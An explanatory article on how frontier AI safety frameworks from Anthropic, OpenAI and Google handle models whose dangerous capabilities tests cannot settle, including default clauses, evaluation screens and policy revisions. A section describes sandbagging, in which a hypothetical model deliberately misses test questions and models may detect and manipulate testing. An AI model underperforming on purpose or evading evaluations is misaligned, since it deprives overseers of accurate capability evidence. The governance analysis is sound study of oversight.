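# Default-to-higher-tier clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks

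## Capability thresholds, safeguard tiers and the default between them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer specifies in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it will apply to a model that has them. Each such capability is called a capability threshold, and the stronger protections that go with it form a higher tier. Some frameworks also contain a default clause, which puts a model in the higher tier unless the developer shows that the model has not reached the threshold. The clause matters when test results are unclear, as they often are for the strongest models.

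The first frontier AI safety framework appeared in September 2023. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR, the non-profit that proposed the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks are based on capability thresholds. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to do so.

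The three developers that matter most here use terms that are not equivalent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, numbers its sets of safeguards as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), so ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind instead name levels of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

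### If this capability, then these safeguards

Every framework of this kind is built on an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if Y is not ready.

The primer's worked example concerns biological and chemical weapons. It applies to a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice out of it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both conditions are needed because users can often talk a model out of its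 refusals (a "jailbreak"), and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away.

Tiers therefore tend to have separate deployment and security standards, and a threshold may require only one of them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company needs ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment standard. The company must also make a written case that it has contained the risks from a model pursuing its own goals.

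The Carnegie Endowment primer presents the if-then form as a compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities to arrive soon get real safeguards soon, while people who expect them late or never have to accept little more than some testing. This compromise works only while test results are clear. When they are unclear, someone has to decide whether the sceptics must accept safeguards too, and a default clause is one way to decide this in advance.

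### What testing can settle

A capability evaluation tests whether a model has, or is close to having, a dangerous ability. The ideal test for weapons would give novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and see who managed to build and release the weapon. That test is impossible to run, so evaluators use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one, but this is slow and expensive. Far more often, they ask the model biology or chemistry questions that are strictly easier than the real task.

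A model that fails easy questions is very unlikely to be good at coaching a stranger through months of laboratory work, so failure is decent evidence of safety. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, because coaching takes more than knowing the answers. Such tests are therefore most useful while models are weak, and lose their value at about the time developers most want an answer.

In the post that introduced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described reaching a "zone of ambiguity" in assessing biological risk. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that a more powerful model is available by the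 time they finish.

Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, adds a further difficulty. It includes methods such as training the model not to refuse, giving it tools, improving the prompts and letting it compute for longer. METR warns that a test without this effort can badly understate what other people could get the model to do. Even a serious effort can miss capabilities, because others may later find better methods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities if it has memorised similar problems.

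Showing that a model has reached a threshold (ruling it in) is therefore a separate task from showing that it has not (ruling it out). Either attempt can fail, and for many current models both do.

### One ambiguous model under three policies

A hypothetical developer has an ordinary safeguard tier and a higher one. Its threshold for the higher tier is a gain of 25 percentage points in the share of novices who can complete a demanding laboratory plan for a harmless stand-in organism. Its model, Heron, has already answered the easy question sets as well as specialists do, so the developer can't use low scores to argue that the model is safe. The developer recruits sixty science graduates, of whom thirty work with Heron and thirty with a search engine. Twelve succeed in the Heron group and eight in the search engine group.

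The measured gain is 13 points, but with groups this small, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 37. That range includes both no gain and gains above the threshold of 25, so the developer has not established whether the true gain reaches the threshold.

Under a rule-in policy, the higher tier applies only once the developer has shown that the model reached the threshold, so Heron stays in the ordinary tier. Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, has wording of this type. It says the company applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold.

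Under a rule-out policy, the higher tier applies until the developer has shown that the model is below the capability threshold. Heron therefore goes into the higher tier, based on the same sixty graduates.

A policy may also have no rule for doubt. It covers models that have reached the threshold and models that have not, but nobody can tell which group Heron belongs to. A literal reader would leave Heron in the ordinary tier, since nobody has found that it reached the threshold. A cautious safety team could put it in the higher tier without breaking any rule. The policy leaves the choice to whoever is in charge. OpenAI's 2025 framework is close to this type. Its internal safety group may determine that a model has crossed a threshold, determine that it has not, or ask for deeper research, but these outcomes do not cover doubt that remains after the research.

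| What the developer can establish | Rule-in policy | Rule-out policy | No rule for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain is below 25 points | Ordinary tier | Ordinary tier | Ordinary tier |
| Neither (Heron) | Ordinary tier | Higher tier | Whichever the decision-maker chooses |
| The gain is 25 points or more | Higher tier | Higher tier | Higher tier |

The policies differ only in the middle row, so how much a default clause matters depends on how many models fall in that row and how long they stay there.

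The choice of policy also affects whether the developer has a reason to seek better evidence. If Heron's true gain is about 13 points, a study would probably need roughly 125 people in each group for the interval to fall entirely below 25. The developer has a reason to pay for that study under the rule-out policy, because a good result would move Heron out of the higher tier, but not under the rule-in policy, where Heron is already in the lower tier and the study could at best keep it there.

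The Heron example is simpler than real cases, where most thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Two careful readers of the same results could disagree about what "significantly" means before they even considered the statistics.

### The four parts of a default clause

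A default clause has four parts: a trigger, a consequence, an exit and a decision-maker. Clauses that sound alike can have very different effects if they differ in one of these parts. The clearest example of a default clause is Anthropic's, which was in force from 2024 until early 2026. If the company could not make "the required showing" after comprehensive testing, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

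The trigger is the failure of proof that activates the clause. For Anthropic, it was being unable to rule out the risk. A developer could define the trigger more narrowly, for instance by requiring some positive sign of danger, but the clause would then not cover a model for which the evidence was merely thin. Anthropic took the broader approach in a footnote, which said there might be "a substantial period" in which its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

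The consequence of a default clause is what the developer must do once it treats a model as having crossed a threshold. The strongest form requires everything that a proven crossing would, which can take many staff. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Its clause also required it to test the model against the next threshold up, to confirm that ASL-4 was unnecessary. A weaker clause might require only extra monitoring or only the tier's security measures, so the words "treat as" don't by themselves show how much a developer must do.

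The exit is the showing that lifts the default or prevents it from applying. It largely determines how strict a clause is, because it sets the standard of proof, and a default with an easy exit differs little from no default. Heron went into the higher tier because its developer had to exclude a 25-point gain with 95 per cent confidence. If the policy had required only that the best estimate fall below 25, Heron would have met the requirement immediately, with a best estimate of 13. The burden of proof would still have been on the developer, who could still have described the policy as precautionary.

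The decider is the person or body that judges whether the showing succeeds. At Anthropic, the deciders were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Phrases like "sufficiently far below" leave plenty to judgement, so who decides can matter as much as the wording.

### Safety margins and findings

Default clauses are different from safety margins, though people often confuse the two. A margin lowers the threshold so that safeguards begin before a model reaches the dangerous level. The Carnegie Endowment primer calls this a "buffer" and explains that the tests are easier than the real task, so a developer can act when results suggest that the dangerous capability is near. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which are test results set below a CCL as a warning, are a similar kind of margin.

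A margin does not replace a default. If Heron's developer lowers its line from 25 points to 15 but keeps its rule-in policy, Heron still stays in the ordinary tier, because its interval of −10 to 37 includes the new line. The margin changes what the developer must establish but doesn't specify which tier applies if the developer can't establish it. A margin can also move a model into the higher tier without a default clause. A second model with a precisely measured gain of 18 points would move up under the lowered line because the developer would have established that the model had passed it.

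A policy can combine a margin with a default. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was well short of the threshold, and to act as though the model had crossed the threshold if it could not show this. The policy no longer fixed the size of the margin. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the 2024 revision dropped an earlier sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

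A precautionary designation can also be confused with a finding, which is a conclusion that the model has passed the threshold. A precautionary designation puts a model in the higher tier without a finding, either because a default clause requires it or because the developer chooses to. OpenAI's handling of Astra, then an unreleased model, shows the difference. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical abilities in cyberattack. As a precaution, it tightened security and paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet the stricter controls. After more tests, OpenAI made a finding, stating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

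Developers can apply much the same safeguards to a model that has crossed a capability threshold and to one they cannot show is below it. A model's place in the higher tier therefore does not show that it is dangerous, and anyone who assumes it does will overestimate what the tests have established. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution, then found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

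## Untested, partly tested and inconclusively tested models

Heron's developer had finished its study, but doubt about a model often arises because nobody has tested it yet, the testers are still at work, or they finished without trying very hard to find out what the model can do. A clause that applies when results are unclear does not automatically apply when there are no results.

An untested model has had no dangerous-capability evaluation of its own. A partly tested model has had some evaluation, but the testing is unfinished or the elicitation was weak. An inconclusively tested model, such as Heron, has had all the testing its developer planned, but the results don't show whether the model crosses the threshold.

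Anthropic wrote its default clause for models whose test results were inconclusive. The clause took effect only after comprehensive testing, so it did not cover models that never entered that testing. It could also apply to a partly tested model, because Anthropic had to show that its elicitation was good enough.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no general default clause for untested, partly tested or inconclusively tested models. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that oversees the framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, reports that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice goes further than the 2025 framework requires, but OpenAI has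 not committed to repeating it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has rules for when an assessment indicates that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) and for when it indicates that the model has not. It has no specific rule for inconclusive assessments. The nearest equivalent is the alert threshold, which triggers closer analysis and a response plan when a model reaches it.

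| State of the evidence | Anthropic (version 2.2, 2025) | OpenAI (2025) | Google (version 3.1, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Ordinary tier, if the model is not much stronger than the last fully tested one | No new safeguards, if the model has no plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | Later versions keep the first version's result unless they are materially stronger |
| Partly tested | Higher tier if weak testing defeats the showing; no explicit rule while tests are running | Safety Advisory Group decides | No rule, but the assessment must precede the first external release |
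| Inconclusively tested | Higher tier | Safety Advisory Group decides | No rule beyond the alert threshold |

Even Anthropic's bottom row was less automatic than it looks, because the company also judged whether its results were inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

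### Which models get a full assessment

A full assessment takes a lot of work. Anthropic aimed to finish one in about a month, and OpenAI cited its faster pace of releases as a reason to rely on automated tests. Each developer therefore screens its models first.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if it showed a gain on automated tests in risky subjects equivalent to four times the Effective Compute (explained below), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at their discretion. If a model met neither criterion and the officer did not order one, "no further testing is necessary".

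Such a model stayed in the lower tier by default. No one had to show that it was below the threshold, and it kept the ASL-2 safeguards based on an older model's results. This is reasonable in that the older model's assessment had to leave some headroom for later improvements, so a slightly stronger successor should still fall within it. But the argument works only if the earlier assessment was sound and the developer can tell what counts as "slightly stronger".

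Anthropic measured that with Effective Compute, which expresses a performance gain as the extra computing that would have produced the same gain. Let P(C) be the score that the older model's training recipe would reach with an amount C of computing, and let C₀ be the amount the older model used. A new model with score p then has an Effective Compute increase of K, where P(K × C₀) = p.

Suppose the older model took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its successor uses twice as many operations and better algorithms, and it scores as well as the older training method would have with 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Effective Compute has then increased by a factor of 4.1, the product of a factor of 2 from additional computing and about 2.05 from better algorithms. A limit on raw computing would count only the factor of 2.

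If a developer fully assesses a model in January and releases stronger ones in March, April and May, at 1.8, 3.2 and 3.9 times January's Effective Compute, none of the later models needs full testing on that criterion. A June model at 4.1 times does, although it has only about 5 per cent more Effective Compute than May's. Each model is compared with the last fully assessed one, so the developer can't put off full testing indefinitely by taking small steps.

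If the June model never appears, the developer must still do a full assessment in July, when six months of improvements will have accumulated. That assessment must cover every model it still has in use, including the one at 1.8. The rule covered existing models because elicitation keeps improving after a model's release.

If the June model does appear and passes, it becomes the new baseline, and the next compute trigger is at 16.4 times January's level. That is a large increase to allow before compute triggers another test if the model passed only narrowly. A footnote in Version 2.2 addressed this by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer set a limit below fourfold for a model only just under a capability threshold.

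One weakness of the screen was its imprecision. Anthropic called Effective Compute a fairly new concept and its measurement an open research question, so probably no one could have reliably told 3.9x from 4.1x. Version 2.2 had a default for an inconclusive assessment but none for an inconclusive screen, so the only remedy was the officer's discretion.

The other weak point was post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that follow the main training run, or pretraining. Anthropic planned to track Effective Compute during pretraining. But by April 2025 OpenAI was reporting that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. A developer could add those gains to a pretrained model it had already assessed while barely raising its Effective Compute. Anthropic included the six-month criterion to cover such gains,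 and used calendar time only because it had no better way to measure them.

### Anthropic's late and weak evaluations of 2024

The six-month interval relaxed the three-month interval in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023. When Anthropic replaced that policy in October 2024, it published a list of places where it had fallen short of its own rules.

The company had completed its most recent evaluations three days late. Some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy required, and relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It had also replaced its placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.

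Anthropic said its three-day delay in testing, which hardly matters in itself, let its teams improve their elicitation. It also doubled the interval between tests, partly to avoid rushed work. Developers that test often may test badly. A longer interval allows better tests but leaves model improvements unexamined for longer.

The missing techniques matter more, because this is a documented case of models staying in the ordinary tier after only partial testing. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the models. That was plausible for its 2024 models, but the company was estimating the effect of techniques it had left out of its tests.

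The later wording might not have changed the outcome. Version 2.2 required testers to use models without safety training and to fine-tune them, at a minimum, to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, including expert prompting, but the minimum steps did not include best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting. If the same gap had recurred, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have had to decide whether it invalidated the showing.

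### What triggers testing at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. A Safeguards Report is the company's written account of its protections against a given risk. The framework does not use a multiplier or a time interval to decide which deployments it covers. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier. They also include changes in how people can use an old model that are big enough to make the earlier reports inapplicable, such as releasing its weights.

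The exemption for risks that a Safeguards Report already covers is easy to defend, since a model with the higher tier's protections gains little from another test for the same threshold. Exempting models without those protections is harder to defend. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has found to be below High, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased sharply. The framework covers updates again if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Detecting such an increase requires measuring the updated model's capabilities, and the framework does not specify how to do so. The Safety Advisory Group decides when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

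Every covered model then takes a set of automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude, without further testing, that it is not High. The group can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies, but this is not routinely required.

Google ties its main assessment to an easily identified event, the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions need another full assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Its staff look for such changes at the end of a round of post-training, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. They may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability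 tests. Alert thresholds, like Anthropic's headroom, cover the time between two full assessments.

An unusual exemption in Google's framework lets the company skip the assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers. The responsible internal body must first find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. For this narrow purpose, Google must treat an untested model as if it had reached a threshold, as a default clause would require. Anthropic's screen instead allowed the company to assume that an untested model had not reached one.

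Anthropic's newer policy has moved away from testing each release against a fixed threshold. Since February 2026 the company has committed to Risk Reports, which describe the safety of its models as of the date of publication. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer would not need a new one for every release. To apply an existing analysis to a new model, someone would have to judge whether the model belonged to that category.

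### Internal use before the tests are finished

A developer's own staff can use a model long before the public does, and often before anyone knows which tier it belongs in.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy counted employees as users. It allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Taken literally, this barred Anthropic from keeping a copy of a notably stronger model that was still awaiting test results, because the model met neither condition. Testing a model requires storing it, so the sensible reading is that the company had a grace period of about a month, the time it allowed itself for testing. The policy did not specify which safeguards applied during that month.

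OpenAI's 2025 framework uses forecasts to cover some models whose capabilities testing has not settled. It requires additional safeguards during development for a model that has reached Critical or that the company expects to reach it. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to begin work on the safeguards before any formal decision, which is a much weaker duty than having them in place.

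OpenAI had partly tested Astra when it announced precautions for the model on 7 August 2026. It was relying on preliminary evaluations from the previous few days and was still running benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, having previously required it only for reinforcement learning and evaluations. It estimated that such monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. On 18 August, only some of Astra's training and evaluation runs met the stricter security requirements, and a significant number of workloads were still on hold. Safety and alignment work had priority to resume.

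Strict safeguards can therefore slow the tests that would show whether the model needs those safeguards. In Astra's case the delay was short, since OpenAI reached its finding on 1 September. The delay would be a bigger problem for a smaller company, or one whose tests took months.

Google's framework makes the first external release a deadline for its risk process but sets no equivalent deadline for internal use, though the company also runs the process during development "as appropriate". For misuse risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, the framework requires deployment safeguards only for external use. For models that could automate AI research, it also requires them for high-risk internal deployments.

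Google can't determine before internal use whether a model has reached one of its thresholds for AI research. A model reaches this threshold once the company has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially compared with historical rates. Because the evidence comes from employees working with the model, no clause could require them to wait for that evidence before using it. A developer can at most protect the model in advance, based on a forecast.

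In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would have to argue for safety while the model was still changing, when test results are most provisional. OpenAI was still working on a framework to implement this.

### A model that changes after its tests

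Testers usually evaluate a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. Suppose a developer finishes testing one, continues reinforcement learning for three more weeks, and releases a version that is much better at writing code.

Under Anthropic's version 2.2, this model would probably not have needed a second full assessment. Its pretraining is the same, so its Effective Compute has hardly changed, and three weeks is well short of six months. The protection came from the first assessment, for which Anthropic had to forecast how much further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round, and allow for customers fine-tuning the model and thieves improving a stolen copy. The company said that such effects were very difficult to estimate and called its forecasts informal, and an informal forecast is most likely to miss unusually large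 gains made in three weeks.

Google's framework fits this case best, because its staff check for material changes when a post-training run ends. But they could find a large gain in coding and decide it does not affect the case for release. At OpenAI, the outcome would depend on whether anyone regarded the gain as unexpected. A developer that planned for the improvement might therefore have less reason to retest than one that did not expect it, which seems backwards.

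### A model that underperforms on purpose

All of this assumes that a model does its best when testers ask it to. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model does worse on an evaluation than it would in real use. Asking more questions of the same kind will not help, because the model can fail those too.

When a model sandbags, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored had it not sandbagged. For ordinary tests, the framework instead treats the measured result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

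A hypothetical model gets 40 questions right on a 100-question test where a score of 60 is the warning level. Testers notice that it fails questions it answers correctly in ordinary work, and they estimate that it deliberately missed between 10 and 25 questions it could have answered. The middle of that range would put its score at 57 or 58, just under the warning level, while the upper bound would put it at 65, which is over. Using the upper bound counts the doubt against the model, as a default clause would.

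The rule is weaker than its arithmetic makes it look, because OpenAI lists it only as a potential response in a Research Category, an area it is studying but has not yet formally included in its thresholds. The framework gives no method for calculating the bound, and a score over the warning level only means that the model may have reached the threshold, so the Safety Advisory Group still has to decide whether it has. If testers suspect sandbagging but cannot tell how much the model is holding back, the only safe upper bound is a perfect score. The rule would then become a full default to the higher tier, and a developer keen to release the model would have a strong reason to choose a lower bound.

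Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no separate rule for sandbagging and arguably did not need one, because the company already had to explain its test results and check that they reflected the model's real capabilities. If it had good reason to suspect that a model was failing tests deliberately, it could not have met that requirement, and the default would have applied. By 2026 Anthropic was less confident about what tests could establish. It expected to keep meeting its own recommended standard on sabotage by AI systems but declined to guarantee it, because models may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

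## Anthropic's wording from 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023 and July 2026 Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, three of which contain the default clause. The clause first appeared in version 2.0, on 15 October 2024, and its operative words stayed the same in versions 2.1 and 2.2. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, after a little over sixteen months in force. The company's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

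| Version | In force from | What bears on doubtful models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Tests set in advance, with a sixfold safety buffer |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Default clause: ASL-3 unless the company can argue that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Same clause, with new upper thresholds |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Same clause, with a slightly narrower ASL-3 security standard |
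| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No clause; Risk Reports begin |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | No clause; the company notes that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No clause; an oversight trust can ask for outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No clause; new definition of the upper weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No clause; new definition of the automated-research threshold |

### Version 1.0: tests set in advance

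In its first policy, Anthropic used "ASL" for both models and safeguards. Tests determined a model's class, and the class determined its safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's current policy describes this earlier method, which the company later gave up. Anthropic specified its tests beforehand and had its board approve them, and the policy fixed details such as spending 1 per cent of compute on elicitation. One threshold concerned models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help, and reaching it automatically triggered the stricter safeguards.

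The sixfold buffer was meant to make the tests give a warning before a model reached the dangerous capability. Suppose a model scores just under the warning threshold, and call its Effective Compute 1. If the buffer is accurate, the dangerous capability requires an Effective Compute of at least 6. A new test is due at every fourfold increase, so the developer tests again at 4, which leaves a margin of at least a factor of 1.5.

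This works well if the model improves between tests, but less well if testing underestimated the model's abilities. Suppose weak prompting hid enough ability that the model was as strong as one with three times the compute. The dangerous level would then be only a doubling of compute away, and the next test, at four times the compute, would come too late.

A preset test also produces a result whether or not people trust it. The tier for Heron, the hypothetical model with an uncertain laboratory result, would have depended on which test the board had approved. If the test used the question sets, which Heron answers as well as specialists do, Heron would have moved to ASL-3. If it required a measured gain of 15 points in the laboratory study, Heron's 13-point gain would have kept it at ASL-2, however wide the confidence interval.

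In its account of the 2024 changes, Anthropic presents the duty to argue that a model is below the threshold as new, and it lists no earlier rule for unclear results among the things that duty replaced. The 2023 policy therefore looks most like a rule-in policy with a wide margin. It relied on the size of the buffer to protect against doubt, but Anthropic conceded a year later that its techniques could not predict that size with confidence.

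### Version 2.0: the affirmative case

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on preset tests and began requiring an "affirmative case", a written argument with evidence that the model is far enough below the threshold. The company took the idea from safety cases, documents used in industries such as nuclear power to argue that a plant is safe enough to run.

Anthropic gave practical reasons for the switch. Tests fixed in advance could miss new risks, or could be much stricter than the real threshold. The best tests were also changing so often that asking the board to approve each one had become impractical. These are fair points, but the change made it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's conclusions. Judging whether an argument is good enough takes expertise and access to the evidence, whereas anyone can check whether a score is above a line fixed in advance.

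The standard required the model to be "unlikely to reach any relevant Capability Thresholds absent surprising advances" in post-training methods that a moderately resourced group could use. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways someone could cause harm with the model and had left no substantial route untested. It also needed strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those attacks would take. It had to account for its test results, make a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and forecast how results might improve before the next round of testing.

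A case can fail at any of these points. A developer might have excellent test results on one route to a biological weapon and still fall short because it never examined another. Heron's developer fell short only on its statistics.

These versions use the phrase "affirmative case" for two arguments. The default clause depends on the argument that a model has not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Once a model has crossed it, the phrase refers to the argument that the company has contained the risks from the model pursuing its own goals.

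In version 2.0, Anthropic promised that it "will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it cannot make that argument. The sentence appears in the opening summary and in the section on capability decisions, and its wording is unchanged in both places in version 2.2.

The policy let Anthropic deploy a model that was far enough from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold and had the ASL-3 safeguards. A model like Heron fits neither description, because nobody knows whether it has passed a threshold. By treating it "as though" it had, Anthropic could release it with the ASL-3 safeguards. The clause was a restriction, as people usually read it, but it also allowed Anthropic to release a model whose abilities it could not determine.

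### The clause in its four parts

The clause appears twice, with slightly different triggers. In the summary, it applies if "we are unable to make the required showing". In the body, it applies if "we determine we are unable" to do so. Under the summary's wording, the clause applies if the argument is bad, even if everyone at Anthropic believes it, whereas under the body's wording it applies only once Anthropic recognises that the argument has failed. The body's wording is probably the operative one, because the body sets out the procedure.

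The footnote about a long period of doubt supports the same reading. In it, Anthropic wrote that if it could not rule out the risk "to our satisfaction", it would "thus choose to implement the Required Safeguards". The word "choose" is odd because the clause itself says "will". The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was obliged to act once it was unsatisfied, but whether it was satisfied was a matter of judgement. An outsider who thought the case was weak could not activate the clause.

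The footnote is also the best evidence of what Anthropic expected from the default. Anthropic expected to run ASL-3 safeguards on models that might turn out not to need them, and to do so for a long time rather than for the few weeks it might take to get results. It set no limit on how long.

As a consequence, Anthropic had to upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards required for the threshold in question and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. The follow-up used the same procedure as the original assessment, so Anthropic had to show that the model was well short of the next threshold too, even though the model might not have needed ASL-3.

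In version 2.0, part of this check depended on ASL-4 thresholds that Anthropic was still working on. The company committed to testing models against these "forthcoming Capability Thresholds". If a model had fallen under the clause in November 2024, Anthropic would have had to write the upper threshold before it could show that the model was below it.

The follow-up checked only whether the model needed an even higher tier, and the clause did not oblige the company to settle the original question. This fits the long period foreseen in the footnote, but it weakens one advantage of a rule-out policy, the incentive to resolve uncertainty. Heron's developer had a reason to pay for a larger study because a good result would release it from the higher tier. A developer that had already built the safeguards and was content to keep them could leave the question unresolved.

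Anthropic could avoid the higher standard by making the affirmative case, which the text describes more as a way to stay at ASL-2 than as a way to return to it. If the case succeeded, Anthropic would "continue to apply the ASL-2 Standard". The section on capability decisions has no procedure for returning a model from ASL-3 to ASL-2 after better evidence arrives. Presumably, making the case successfully later would have allowed the return, since the clause applied only while the case was lacking.

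The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision using written reports. To leave a model in the lower tier, staff had to write a Capability Report arguing that the threshold was far enough away. If the two officers decided to deploy the model, they first had to share the report and the feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. Both were told of the decision but did not have to approve it.

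When a model moved to a higher tier, staff had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the new protections met the standard. The same two officers had to accept the report and reapprove it at least once a year. If the argument failed, the company would restrict deployment and further scaling. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 therefore required separate arguments about what the model could do and how well the safeguards worked, and stated what would happen if either failed.

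### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: same words, different effect

Anthropic left the clause alone in the next two revisions, but it changed the thresholds and tiers that the clause referred to.

In March 2025 Anthropic added an upper weapons threshold in version 2.1, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already had the relevant experts. The follow-up check could then test models against a defined threshold. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 but put off describing what ASL-4 would involve.

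The same revision split the threshold for AI research in two. Under version 2.0, a model reached the single threshold either by doing all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. If Anthropic could not rule out the first ability, it could not rule out the threshold as a whole, and it had said it expected to need security beyond ASL-3, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". After the split, Anthropic could fail to rule out the first ability, apply ASL-3 security, and separately argue that dramatic acceleration was a long way off.

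In version 2.1, Anthropic also withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct, numbered groups, which is probably true. Still, the old commitment would have required Anthropic to define the next set of tests before they were needed.

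Version 2.2 made a smaller change, to what the higher tier required. ASL-3 security had left only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state out of scope. From 14 May 2025 it left out all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who already had, or could ask for, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. This reasoning is plausible, but the revision shows that a developer can change what a default clause requires without rewording the clause. It came days before Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic placed under ASL-3.

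### Version 3.0: from tiers to Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after admitting, in its decision on Claude Opus 4.6, that the showing for automated research was getting harder to make. The new policy dropped the clause that would have applied if the showing had failed. The timing invites suspicion, though Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because one developer acting alone could not keep the world's overall risk low.

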